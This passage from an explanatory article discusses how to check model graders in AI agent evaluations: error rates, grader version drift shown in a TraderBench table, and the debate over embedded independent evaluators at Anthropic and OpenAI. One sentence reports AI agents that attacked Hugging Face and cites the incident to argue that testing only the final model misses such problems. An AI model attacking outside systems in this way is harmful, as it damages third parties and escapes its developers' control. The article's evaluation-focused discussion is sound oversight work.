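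The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise bad conversations. The team tests this with the 50 planted failures, which it makes by damaging good conversations. If the reviewers spot only 35 of the 50, they are probably missing about 30% of similar failures among the real conversations. Finding no failures in 300 passes would then support an upper limit of about 1.4% (1% divided by 0.7). The grader should mark the same 50, and the team must exclude them from the pass rate.

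The samples of passes and fails also need different weights. Suppose the staff reject 6 of the 300 passes and accept 30 of the 200 fails. They have accepted 324 of 500 conversations, or about 65%, but that is not an estimate of the agent's success rate, because the plan deliberately included too many fails. The correct calculation applies each error rate to its own group:

- 2% of the 9,000 passes are bad, which leaves 8,820 good ones.
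- 15% of the 1,000 fails are good, which adds 150.

The estimated success rate is therefore 8,970 out of 10,000, or 89.7%, which is close to the grader's 90% because the grader's errors nearly cancel out. But the grader still passes about 180 bad conversations. Because the sample contained only six of these, the true number could be from about 70 to 390. The same figures provide the error rates for the correction formulas.

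These estimates apply only to one grader, one rubric and one version of the agent. After changing the grader, the team can first have the new version mark the 500 real conversations that already have labels, which costs almost nothing. The team also needs fresh labels, because adjusting a grader until it matches the old ones makes it look better than it is. If the refund policy changes, some old labels may become wrong, and people have to redo them.

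### Why the grader's version has to stay fixed

At MagicSchool, the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a supplier had upgraded the model behind the grader. Staff spent time investigating, although the products had not become worse.

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a score can depend on the grader. GPT-5.2 answered a set of financial tasks once, and three models then graded the same answers.

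| Section | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in company data | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Financial reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
| Options trading | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |
| **Overall** | **66.5** | **61.9** | **55.2** | **11.3** |

The cryptocurrency score hardly moved because a formula calculates it from simulated trades, using measures such as the total return and the largest loss. The section with the widest range had just 18 tasks, so a few disagreements could have shifted it a lot. The overall differences were still large enough to change the ranking. When GPT-5.2 was the grader, it came third of 12 models, 2.4 points behind the leader. If a team had switched the grader to Gemini 3 Flash between tests and compared GPT-5.2's new score with the other models'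 old ones, GPT-5.2 would have appeared to be first.

A team should specify an exact model version, if the supplier offers one, and save it with the prompt, rubric and settings. When the supplier retires that version, the team can run the old and new graders on the same stored answers before switching.

Using the same grader version makes scores comparable, but it doesn't make them correct. Yuan and colleagues had no expert scores for these answers, so their comparison can't show which grader was right about the 28.8 points. They recommend measuring performance directly where possible, and otherwise using several graders and checking them against experts.

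### Advice from Anthropic, Google and NIST

The three organisations advise on different parts of the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, because the results help it decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to train next. It wants these evaluations to cover both harmful requests and innocent ones that could end badly, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

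Google's advice from October covers only the grader. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company recommends that teams grade the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. It also advises them to compare the grader with experts using a measure that allows for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, and to use separate graders for separate criteria and at least two different models on the same output.

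NIST's 2023 framework on how organisations manage risk predates most model graders. It recommends that organisations evaluate their own measurement methods and involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

All three say somebody should check the measurement itself, but they differ in how much they rely on people. Google suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice, without immediate human review, when grading gets worse. Disagreement is a warning sign that is easy to collect, but models share many mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a grade is right. Anthropic's advice on wellbeing tests asks for more human work. It says researchers should check graders against expert labels, report the agreement and read a sample of transcripts themselves. It also lists using a model to grade itself or related models as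 a common fault, although Anthropic's own audits have used Claude models to judge Claude.

As a rough guide, Anthropic also suggests testing with at least 100 different items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single questions. If a model passes about half the items, its score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 items and three with 1,000. These margins don't include the grader's errors, and the guide doesn't specify how many expert labels a team needs to measure them.

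### What independent evaluators add

A developer's own staff may know that a bad result would delay a release, and readers of a published score can't check the evidence behind it. Independent evaluators can help with both problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders with access to that information can publish their conclusions.

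In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without some of the evidence for it, so it would help if METR marked where it had removed something.

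Working inside a company lets evaluators see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and nobody can assess those by sending the model test questions. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do such work itself, but the timing of the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

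OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and the planned investigations valuable, but objects that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can restrain it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges believes that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw if they applied to it.

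Gyges wrote this a month before the October announcement. METR's right to publish without a veto addresses part of the criticism, because METR can now embarrass Anthropic even if it can't stop a release. The other objections still apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

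Money also makes it hard to keep evaluators independent. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, but its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows that other financial ties can remain. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI as part of its business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

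Evaluators with access also need good methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests. Evaluators inside a company could apply the review plan to the company's most important safety scores. They would draw the random sample of transcripts themselves, label it without seeing the grader's verdicts, and publish both error rates. If the company chose the transcripts for them, it could leave out the ones its grader got wrong, even unintentionally.
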